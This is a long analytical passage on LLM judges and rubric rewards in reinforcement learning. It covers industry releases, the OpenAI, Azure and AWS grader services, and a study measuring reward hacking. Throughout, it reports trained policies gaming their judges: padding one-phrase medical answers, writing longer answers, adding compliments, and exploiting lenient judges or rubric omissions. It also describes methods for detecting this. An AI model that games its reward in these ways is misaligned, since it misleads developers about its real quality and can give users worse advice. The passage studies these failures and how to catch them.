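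V4 is evidently a capable writer, but these results can't show how much the judge contributed, and the rest of its training makes the question harder. DeepSeek didn't train the final V4 directly on a mixture of rewards. It first trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then combined them through on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token:

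$$L = \sum_{i} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here π_{E_i} is specialist i and w_i is its weight. In this last stage, the final model learns by imitating the specialists, without a reward from a judge, so it has no new opportunity to exploit one. But if a specialist has already learned to exploit its own judge, the final model can learn the same behavior from it.

### Releases with a separate judge

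Other developers keep the judge separate from the policy. The main examples from 2025 are Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and Olmo 3 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ant Group's Rubric Anchors, published in August 2025, is a smaller research project. Its model, Rubicon-preview, starts from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| Model | Judge or reward model | What it sees | What it returns |
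|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct if there is a reference answer, otherwise a scalar reward model | Prompt and answer, plus the reference for Qwen2.5 | A score |
| MiniMax-M1 | Generative reward model | Prompt, answer and a reference answer | A grade on a five-level scale for factual questions; −1, 0 or 1 against the reference for open-ended ones |
| GLM-4.5 | Scalar reward model trained on human preferences, and a judge with rubrics | Prompt and answer, with different rubrics for questions that have an objective answer | A score |
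| Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative reward model trained from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 | Conversation and two answers | A helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking |
| Olmo 3 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off | Prompt and answer, plus a reference if there is one | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Rubicon-preview | Judge with rubrics | Prompt, answer and rubric | Scores on the criteria, which a program combines |

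Judges in this group commonly use reference answers, which makes sense given how much they improved DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on checkable questions. Creative prompts have many good answers besides the reference, so MiniMax rewards responses to those prompts for being better than the reference.

Three of the six judges are Qwen models or descend from one. A preference that Alibaba's training put into Qwen could spread through these judges to models from NVIDIA and the Allen Institute, so a Qwen judge is a poor choice for an independent check on those models.

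NVIDIA arranges the answers to a prompt in a circle, and its judge compares each one only with its two neighbours, so 16 answers take 16 pairwise comparisons. An answer next to two weak ones may look better than it is, but the helpfulness scores reduce this problem because they don't depend only on which answer won.

### Length bias in large training runs

MiniMax reported that its generative reward model preferred longer answers to shorter ones that were as good or better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Before training, the team tried to correct this by varying the length and quality of the judge's examples and by adding adversarial ones, but these measures often failed once reinforcement learning began.

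MiniMax therefore monitored the policy's answers during training and immediately recalibrated the judge when they grew longer without solving the tasks any better. The account omits how often this happened and how much longer the answers had become, so other developers can't tell how serious the problem was.

In Nemotron's training, NVIDIA adjusts each answer's reward according to its length relative to the other answers in the group, so a long answer has to be better than the shorter ones to earn a higher reward. Moonshot set a token limit for K2, but later found that models trained under a strict limit couldn't make good use of extra tokens on harder problems. For K2.5, it alternated between training phases with and without the limit. In a test on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, this cut output tokens by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

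All three companies evidently expected their policies to write too much without a limit on length. The drawback of a length rule is that it applies equally to an answer that is long because it explains the warning signs of internal bleeding and one that is long because it repeats itself.

Ant Group found other forms of reward hacking in its first training runs. The team examined rollouts with unusually high rewards and wrote a defence rubric against the tricks it found. It used the rubric in the later stages of training and reports that training became more stable with it. The rubric targets opening compliments and self-praise, the same two habits that Moonshot forbids. Ant's paper appeared a month after Moonshot released K2, so the two lists may not be independent.

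Z.ai, by contrast, reported no clear sign of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps of a separate GLM-4.5 run that trained only instruction following. Scores on an outside benchmark rose along with the reward, which combined programmed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques. Many instructions, such as word limits, are also easy to check, so the result is encouraging mainly for tasks where programs can support the judge.

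### Before and after the judge reward

None of these large releases includes an experiment that isolates the judge's effect by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with the judge reward and one with an alternative. The best substitute is a comparison of the model's measured performance before and after the stage that used the judge.

Alibaba published scores for Qwen3-32B before and after its last training stage, general reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 89.4 to 93.8 on Arena-Hard, but fell from 81.9 to 81.4 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 67.2 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Alibaba suggests that training on a broader range of tasks reduced the model's specialized ability.

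Lai and colleagues saw the same pattern in their R-Align experiments, but both kinds of score improved in R1's second stage. Neither company's figures can be attributed to a judge, because each stage also used rule-based rewards. Alibaba's stage also covered more than 20 kinds of task and took some of its reward from a scalar model.

Ant's result comes closer to isolating the effect of rubric rewards, because Rubicon-preview differs from the Qwen3 model it started from only by Ant's additional training, which used rubric rewards and just over 5,000 examples. The model's average score on a set of open-ended benchmarks rose by 5.2 points, to 2.4 points above the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Ant also reports that the model kept its general and reasoning abilities. The gain probably comes from the rubric training, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that rubrics were necessary. Training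 on the same examples with a judge that gave one overall rating might have produced much of the same improvement. Another limitation is that model judges scored many of the benchmarks.

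## Reinforcement fine-tuning services with graders

A company that wants a judge reward for its own task can buy reinforcement fine-tuning instead of building a training system like Moonshot's or DeepSeek's. The customer writes the scoring function, called the grader, and a cloud provider runs the training. OpenAI announced its version in December 2024 and opened it to developers in May 2025 for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI is now closing the service, but its documentation still shows how the method works outside a research lab. Microsoft sells a version with the same grader formats.

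### What the customer supplies

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a division of labour that needs no knowledge of reinforcement learning from the customer:

1. The customer uploads prompts, at most 50,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each prompt can carry extra fields for the grader, such as a reference answer.
2. The customer defines a grader that gives any answer a number.
3. The service samples several rollouts for each prompt and runs the grader on each one.
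4. The service updates the policy so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely, and repeats the process until the data run out or the customer stops the job.

OpenAI suggests starting with a few dozen to a few hundred examples. It also publishes a record of one step from a real job. The step took 12 minutes and required about 500 judgments by GPT-4o. The judge used roughly 190,000 tokens, while the policy used 1.7 million for reasoning, so judging was a small part of the computation in that job.

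The customer sees two main curves, which show the average reward on the training prompts and on the test prompts. The service keeps the three checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) with the highest average reward on the test prompts. This is a sensible default if the grader is sound, but if the policy has learned to exploit the grader, it will tend to keep the checkpoints that exploit the grader best. OpenAI tells customers to read the model's answers before using the model.

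### The types of grader

OpenAI's *Graders* lists four basic types and a way of combining them:

| Grader | How it scores a rollout |
|---|---|
| String check | 1 or 0, depending on whether the text equals or contains a reference |
| Text similarity | How closely the wording matches a reference, by a standard measure such as BLEU or ROUGE |
| Score model | A judge follows the customer's prompt and returns a number along with its reasoning steps |
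| Python | The customer's own code returns a number, within two minutes and without network access |
| Multigrader | A formula combines the scores of other graders |

A grader can insert any field of the training data into its text, so a customer could store a separate rubric with each prompt and pass it to the judge, as in Rubrics as Rewards. The judge must be one of nine OpenAI models, the newest from April 2025.

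OpenAI advises customers to test a judge by collecting answers that human experts have ranked and checking that the judge's scores put them in the same order. It also recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because a pass-or-fail verdict gives the model less information to learn from.

### A security questionnaire

OpenAI's worked example concerns Copernicus, a fictional company whose customers ask about its security. The policy must return a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation based on the company's security document. A string check compares the label with the reference, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1:

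$$r = 0.5 \cdot s_{\text{label}} + 0.5 \cdot s_{\text{explanation}}$$

One question asks whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The document mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". The judge's prompt includes several explanations for this question and the score each should get. Suppose the policy answers "yes" and explains, "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest." The label earns 0 and the explanation 0.5, so the reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

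The next table adds three answers. The labels are invented, the explanation scores are OpenAI's, and the last column shows the result if the formula multiplied the two scores.

| Label | Explanation | Label score | Explanation score | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Claims encryption in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Needs review | Confirms encryption at rest, asks for a review of transit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
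| Needs review | "All data is protected with encryption." | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Needs review | "Data is not encrypted in transit." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last answer contradicts its own label and still receives half the reward. A customer can avoid this by combining scores with multiplication or a minimum, which OpenAI's multigraders also allow, but more poor answers will then receive the same reward.

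The score of 0.5 for the unsupported claim about transit is also odd. On the judge's scale, 0 is for answers that invent details of the security document, which this one arguably does, and the vague but harmless sentence about encryption gets only 0.25. A policy trained on this grader could learn to make confident overstatements rather than vague but true statements, at least in the explanation.

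A more basic problem with the printed example is that the training prompts contain only the questions. The security document appears only in the judge's prompt, so the model being trained would have to learn the company's rules from the scores its claims receive. A customer who copied the example should probably add the document to the training prompts as well.

### When OpenAI advises against it

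OpenAI lists five conditions for using the service. The customer must be able to express the task through one of the graders, and the starting model's scores must be above the minimum and below the maximum. The other three conditions are more informative about where judge rewards can work.

The first test is that qualified experts, working independently with the same information as the model, should arrive at the same answer. OpenAI's suggested uses include diagnosis from a patient's history and finding relevant passages in case law. Medical advice would often fail this test. The physicians who checked HealthBench answers often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even though agreeing on that is easier than independently writing the same answer.

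Taken literally, the condition would exclude most of the prompts for which developers want a judge. It seems meant for tasks with a reference answer. Two doctors might answer the warfarin question differently and still agree that a good reply mentions bleeding. A customer could grade only the points on which its experts agree, but then the reward would not cover the rest, including how urgent the reply should sound.

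A customer sometimes has the authority to settle a disagreement. Copernicus decides what its own security document means, and a law firm can decide how its lawyers should review a contract. A grader can enforce these rules even if others in the profession disagree with them. The services are therefore more useful for company procedures than for questions on which experts are divided and the customer has no special authority, such as how to treat a borderline medical case.

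The second condition is that the model must already succeed sometimes. If each rollout has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one success only about 15% of the time, and at 0% there is nothing to reinforce. A judge that gives partial credit eases this condition, provided the credit tracks real progress, because it can score a slightly better answer above a poor one before any rollout is fully correct.

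OpenAI's third requirement is that a policy must not be able to score well by guessing. If a policy picks the right label for a bad reason, the update reinforces the bad reasoning as well. The security questionnaire meets this requirement poorly because four of its six sample questions have the label "yes" and none has "no". A policy that always answered "yes" would get an average reward of 0.33 from the labels alone. The six rows are only an illustration, and elsewhere OpenAI advises customers to balance their labels or split broad classes into narrower ones.

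### The cookbook experiment

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers, trained o4-mini on short medical questions. Each question describes a patient, and o4-mini must reply with exactly one phrase, such as the name of a disease or treatment. OpenAI drew 100 training and 100 test questions at random from a public dataset.

The first grader compared strings, giving similar wording a weight of 0.85 and an exact match a weight of 0.15. It scored "hypopituitarism" at 0.48 when the right answer was "pituitary adenoma", mostly because the two share letters. The reward stagnated during training, which OpenAI attributes to the signal not being rich enough.

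OpenAI then had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The judge added 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a disease of the same family and 0.15 for partly overlapping terms, and subtracted 0.10 for an unrelated answer. Scores soon jumped, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, because the policy had started to pad its one-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, not because it had become better at medicine. Where the reference answer was simply to continue unfractionated heparin, a blood thinner, the policy also recommended starting warfarin and described how long to overlap the two drugs.

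The hack isn't surprising, because the judge, GPT-4.1, received the reference answer and the policy's answer but neither the question nor the instruction to reply with one phrase. It therefore couldn't detect that a long answer broke that instruction. Its scoring rules also gave points for each kind of match and took none away for extra text.

For the third grader, OpenAI used the padded answers as examples of what to penalize. The new prompt has the judge assign each answer to one of six levels:

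| Level | Relation to the reference answer | Clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same concept or an accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same concept with a minor difference, such as a missing "left" | 0.85 |
| 3 | Same family of diseases or drugs, wrong type | 0.45 |
| 4 | Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| 5 | Only a partly shared mechanism | 0.10 |
| 6 | Unrelated | 0.00 |

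An unrelated answer gets 0. For the others, the judge computes

$$r = 0.9\,c + 0.1\,\ell - 0.05\,m$$

where c is the clinical score, ℓ is the similarity in spelling, and m is 1 if the answer leaves out an important word from a short list, such as "acute" or "left". Padding now lowers ℓ, and similar wording counts for much less than before.

One of the prompt's own examples is wrong. It scores the answer "pancreatitis" 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis", but "acute" is on the list of important words, so the formula gives 0.793. GPT-4.1 didn't follow the formula reliably either. It scored "carotid duplex ultrasound" 0.5525 against the reference "carotid doppler", but no level includes that score, since level 3 ends at 0.505 and level 2 begins at 0.715. A customer could avoid such errors by having the judge choose only the level and a program calculate the score, though this may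 take more work than is obvious from OpenAI's multigraders.

OpenAI tested the models three times on the same 100 questions, with the third grader as judge:

| Model | Average score | Range over three runs | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.667 | 0.649–0.676 | 424 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.719 | 0.713–0.724 | 1,820 |
| o3, a larger OpenAI model | 0.678 | 0.649–0.714 | 353 |

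OpenAI calls this a gain of about 5 points in accuracy, but the score comes from the same grader that supplied the training reward, and o3's score varied by more than this gain from one run to the next. The earlier string-based score, which wasn't the final training reward, hardly improved. OpenAI expected this because that score mainly measures wording.

The trained model also used more than four times as many reasoning tokens as the base model, although both ran at the medium reasoning setting. It may have learned to think a case through more carefully, as OpenAI suggests, but the base model might also have improved somewhat at a higher setting without any training.

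OpenAI's published distribution of scores makes the result harder to interpret. After training, the number of answers in the top tenth of the scale falls from 24 to 20, and the number in the bottom tenth rises from 4 to 8. An average estimated from these counts would be slightly lower for the trained model than for the base model. The counts and the averages probably come from different runs of the code.

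Some padding also remained after training. When the reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever", the trained model added the infection that caused it and the type of immune reaction, and the judge gave the answer 0.85. The addition could help a doctor, but it broke the instruction to answer in one phrase.

OpenAI used o3 rather than a doctor to check the grader, though it tells customers to use experts in production. The experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn to exploit a loophole in a plausible grader, and how a developer can narrow that loophole by reading the answers, but it is weak evidence that the final model has more medical knowledge.

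### Microsoft's version

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes nearly the same service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. As of June 2026, customers could train o4-mini or, by invitation, GPT-5. Azure offers the same text, judge, Python and combined graders, but customers can use only GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges. In a private preview, the grader can also call the customer's own server, which would let the customer use any judge or query a private database.

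Azure pauses a job when training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job. A resumed job has no further cost limit.

Microsoft advises customers to suspect reward hacking if the training and validation rewards diverge. A divergence can reveal a policy that has memorized its training prompts. But the same grader produces both rewards, so a trick that fools the grader on any prompt will raise both, as happened in the Meta and Yale experiment.

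### Amazon's reward functions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for Bedrock, its platform for using AI models, in December 2025. At first it apparently supported only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model (Morita, *Reinforcement Fine-tuning for Amazon Bedrock has been announced #AWSreInvent*, 2025). *Reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon Nova* (AWS News Feed, 2026) lists four ways customers could train Nova models by February 2026: Bedrock, two SageMaker services that give customers more control, and Nova Forge for agents that work over many turns. Bedrock updates the policy with GRPO, according to the AWS walkthrough *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, available from HKU SPACE.

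On Bedrock, the grader is a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. It receives the conversation with any reference fields and returns a total reward, plus separate scores for monitoring. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* recommends code for objective tasks such as mathematics, and a judge for subjective ones such as chat. A customer who doesn't want to program can choose a judge and write its instructions in the Bedrock console, which turns them into a Lambda function. Functions that customers write themselves can call outside services, but OpenAI's Python graders can't.

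AWS offers judges for tasks on which experts may disagree, while OpenAI tells customers to revise such tasks first. A judge applies one standard without resolving the disagreement, so the customer still has to decide whether that standard is the right one.

AWS gave its most detailed advice in a blog post of 30 April 2026, which HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, reposted as *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*. AWS recommends adding lightweight programmed checks for format, length, language and prohibited content, and having people periodically review a sample of rollouts. It also prefers pass-or-fail verdicts on each criterion to scores from 1 to 10, because judges apply them more consistently. OpenAI prefers smooth scores, but a customer can combine the two approaches by adding up many pass-or-fail verdicts.

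OpenAI and AWS also handle failed judgments differently. OpenAI records a 0 when its judge returns no number, so a good answer can look like the worst in its group. AWS suggests a neutral 0.5, which penalizes good answers less but can overrate bad ones. Excluding the rollout from the update would avoid both errors.

### The legal-contract case

The same AWS post describes a project with an unnamed legal-industry partner. The model reads a contract and a set of guidelines, then writes comments that quote a problematic passage, explain the risk and recommend an action. The partner had only a small dataset of contracts with lawyers' comments. AWS trained Nova 2 Lite with eight rollouts per prompt and used gpt-oss-120b as the judge. In the Meta and Yale experiment, gpt-oss-120b accepted an invented ban on essays.

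The judge scores each comment from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it identifies a real issue in the contract's text, whether the guidelines support it, and whether the recommended action is clear. This scale departs from AWS's own advice about pass-or-fail verdicts. Each comment's score is the average of the three, and the reward is the average score of all comments on the contract.

A comment must quote the contract itself. A comment that quotes the guidelines instead gets a 1 on the first point. But if it gets a 5 on each of the other two, it averages 3.67, which is higher than an accurate comment with a 3 on every point. A program could check the quotation exactly and give no reward for a false one.

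Averaging over comments creates a larger problem. If a contract contains ten serious risks, a policy that finds one and describes it perfectly earns 5, while a policy that finds all ten with comments averaging 4.2 earns only 4.2. The formula doesn't penalize the nine missed risks, which a law firm would presumably care about most. The post leaves out part of the judge's prompt, so another instruction may cover this.

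AWS claims that the trained model scored 4.33 out of 5, the highest among the models it tested, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The scoring counted only the best comment each model produced for each contract, so missed risks and bad comments did not affect the result. AWS acknowledges that this method gives an upper bound on performance.

The model's output was always in a valid format, but so was the output of a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. AWS says the supervised fine-tuned versions had other faults, including repetitive comments, that disappeared with reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since a policy trained on its own answers gets direct feedback on such faults, but AWS's post doesn't report how many there were.

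AWS also says that performance remained strong when it changed the judge's prompt, and concludes that the model had learned general qualities of a good review. It gives no scores for this test and describes the new prompt as similar to the old one. Changing the prompt also can't reveal the judge model's own preferences. The post reports no ratings by the partner's lawyers, who had written the original comments, though these would have been much more informative.

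### The end of OpenAI's service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down fine-tuning, including the supervised kind. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never run a fine-tuning job can't start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
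| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions shut down |
| 30 November 2026 | The Evals dashboard, where customers could inspect graded answers, shuts down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new jobs |

The October date matters more than the January one for reinforcement fine-tuning, because o4-mini was the only base model that OpenAI publicly supported for it. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that o4-mini went offline on 23 October. Unless OpenAI has a private arrangement with some customers, the remaining weeks are useful only for other kinds of fine-tuning.

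OpenAI lets customers use a fine-tuned model only as long as its base model is available, so a company that trained o4-mini on its contracts or security rules loses the fine-tuned model when o4-mini shuts down. The company keeps its prompts, reference answers and grader, but four of the nine models that OpenAI allowed as judges had the same shutdown date as o4-mini, and o3 was due to follow on 11 December. A customer who moves to another provider will often need a new judge as well as a new model to train, and should test the new judge before trusting its scores.

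Azure should be the easiest service to move to because it accepts the same grader formats. Microsoft still listed o4-mini as generally available in June 2026, but customers would need to check how long it will remain so. Amazon's service requires rewriting the grader as a Lambda function.

Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, also offers reinforcement fine-tuning with a judge. Its *Using Model-as-a-Judge for Reward in Reinforcement Fine Tuning* claims that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way beat the original in 93.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts. A model judges that benchmark, and the original may be easy to beat if it had not already been trained to follow instructions. The more dependable advantage for customers is that Qwen2.5's weights are public, so they can repeat the training elsewhere if Fireworks closes its service.

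## How policies exploit judges and rubrics

In OpenAI's cookbook experiment, o4-mini raised its score by padding its answers, because the grader had no rule against padding. This kind of reward hacking exploits a rubric omission, where the judge's verdicts are right but the rubric leaves out something that matters. In other runs, reward hacking exploits a judge error, where the rubric has the relevant rule but the judge misapplies it and credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet.

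Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question awards up to 12 points for a warning about bleeding, advice to call a doctor or pharmacist today, no suggestion to stop the warfarin, and plain wording. One answer says only that people should be careful when mixing medicines, and the judge credits it with the bleeding warning. Another meets all four criteria and then recommends aspirin in place of ibuprofen. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding, but no criterion mentions it, so the answer gets all 12 points. A more accurate judge would not credit the vague answer with the bleeding warning, but it would still give the aspirin answer full marks.

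### A panel to check the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. The team works at Scale AI and includes several people who worked on Rubrics as Rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection. The judge assessed every criterion in a single call, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

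In each subject, the team trained one policy against GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in Rubrics as Rewards, and another against gpt-oss-120b. The reference judge was a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, with the same instructions, but never supplied a reward. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's score therefore comes from the judges' verdicts.

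Before training, the team compared candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy. A wrong credit is a criterion that the judge marks as met but the panel doesn't, and a missed credit is the reverse. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science | Missed credits, medicine | Missed credits, science |
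|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's errors mostly involve giving undeserved credit, especially in science, where it does so in one verdict out of five. Mahmoud and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still choose weaker judges. The smaller gpt-oss-20b comes within two points of gpt-oss-120b, so a decent judge may not need to be very expensive, although nobody trained a policy against the smaller model in this study.

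### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mix real progress with undeserved credit. To separate them, the team looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}(t)\, J_{ik}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}(t)}$$

Here w_ik is the weight of criterion k for prompt i. N_ik(t) is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. J_ik(t) is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

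Suppose at step 100 the judge credits the policy's warfarin answer only for plain wording. At step 125 it also credits the bleeding warning (weight 5) and the advice to call a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3). If the panel accepts the warning but unanimously rejects the credit for the advice, the exploitation rate for this prompt is 3 of the 8 newly credited points, or 37.5%.

The team measured the rate on 300 test prompts per subject:

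| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel judged roughly two-thirds of the newly credited weight undeserved. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger policy from the same family didn't avoid the problem.

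Part of that rise may come from how the rate is calculated, because a criterion that loses its credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next counts as new again. Once a policy has stopped improving, much of what counts as new will be these regained credits, and many of them will be wrong if the judge is lenient. But the policies trained with gpt-oss-120b also produced new answers at each checkpoint, and their rate didn't rise.

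GPT-4o-mini did teach the policy something. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded on 1,000 conversations, gives a similar picture:

| Training judge | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4% | 29.3% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
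| gpt-oss-120b | 21.4% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200, then fell by 1.5 points. That is about a fifth of its earlier gain when calculated from these scores, though the paper reports a quarter. The test has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference of almost 4 points between the final policies is better evidence that the weaker judge did harm.

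The steady rate under gpt-oss-120b is only weak evidence that the rate would stay steady in longer runs. Training of the 7-billion-parameter medical policy stopped at about step 475, whereas some policies in the Meta and Yale experiment learned their most effective exploits after step 700.

### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel of models against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, rather than treating the panel as the truth. The panel models had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1.

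By the experts' standard, gpt-oss-120b is about as accurate as the panel models that checked it. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, an expert might agree with either, so some of the 15–21% could be the panel's mistakes. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it does worse by both the experts' standard and the panel's.

The paper calls its exploitation rates lower bounds, since a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. Requiring all three to agree protects against one model's odd verdict but not against a mistake they share. The expert check also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against these judges, and a policy under training may write answers that are harder to grade. Each configuration had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

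### Three kinds of wrong credit

The team collected 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit across the four main runs. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations by type. Three types were almost equally common. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Share | What the criterion requires | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | A warning about bleeding and a sign to watch for | "Taking both drugs can cause bleeding." |
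| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | A statement that he should keep taking warfarin | "Stop the ibuprofen." |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | A statement that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | "Ibuprofen can interact with other medicines." |

In each example, the judge marks the criterion as met. The first type is the most surprising because the judge was told to return "true" only if an answer met every part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria into single ones prevents that error, but not the other two.

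GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics has fundamental limits. They may be right, but the two judges shared a policy, a set of rubrics and an error classifier, which could make them look more alike than they are. The proportions show that training changed how often the policy benefited from errors much more than it changed the types of error.

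### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive. The team therefore proposed a measure that needs the rubric but no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers to each test prompt. A program then computes how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

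$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, Δ is −0.4, and a token is on average about two-thirds as probable without the rubric. As Δ moves towards zero, the policy comes closer to writing on its own what it would write if it could read the criteria.

These answers are a useful target because they satisfy the rubric well. In medicine, even the untrained policy earned 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini produced when the policy could not see it. Their quality also stayed steady during training.

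In all four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini it never showed that progress had stalled. Missing the stall lowered the panel's score only slightly, however. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the reward's peak left the panel's score 0.45% to 1.81% below its best, compared with at most 0.13% when stopping at the peak of Δ.

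Δ also can't reveal an omission in the rubric, because it measures how close the policy is to answers written for that rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, Δ kept improving until near the end of training, but the resulting policy lost to its starting model when the same panel judged without the rubric.

### When the judge is right and the rubric falls short

For that comparison, the three panel models checked answers to 500 medical prompts against the rubric's criteria. They also rated the answers in pairs without the rubric, scoring both from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, and rated each pair in both orders.

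A majority of the panel reached a clear preference by both methods on 432 prompts. With the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 373 of them (86%). Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%). The ratings show where the trained policy lost:

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
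| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to answers containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer about warfarin includes than every false claim an answer might contain.

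Training improved the policy on the criteria that carried more weight. According to the panel's verdicts, the share of content criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the safety rating in the table fell slightly. The policy learned to include sentences that earned points, but they apparently did not make the advice safer.

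The judgments without a rubric aren't neutral either. The judge has instructions to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it disadvantages a policy whose answers have nearly tripled in length. The rating for factual correctness also depends on the number of false claims, not their share. In the paper's data, meeting more of the content criteria correlated with the number of false claims (0.20) but not with their share of all claims (−0.01). So the policy may have made more claims at about the same accuracy, which would still expose readers to more false ones.

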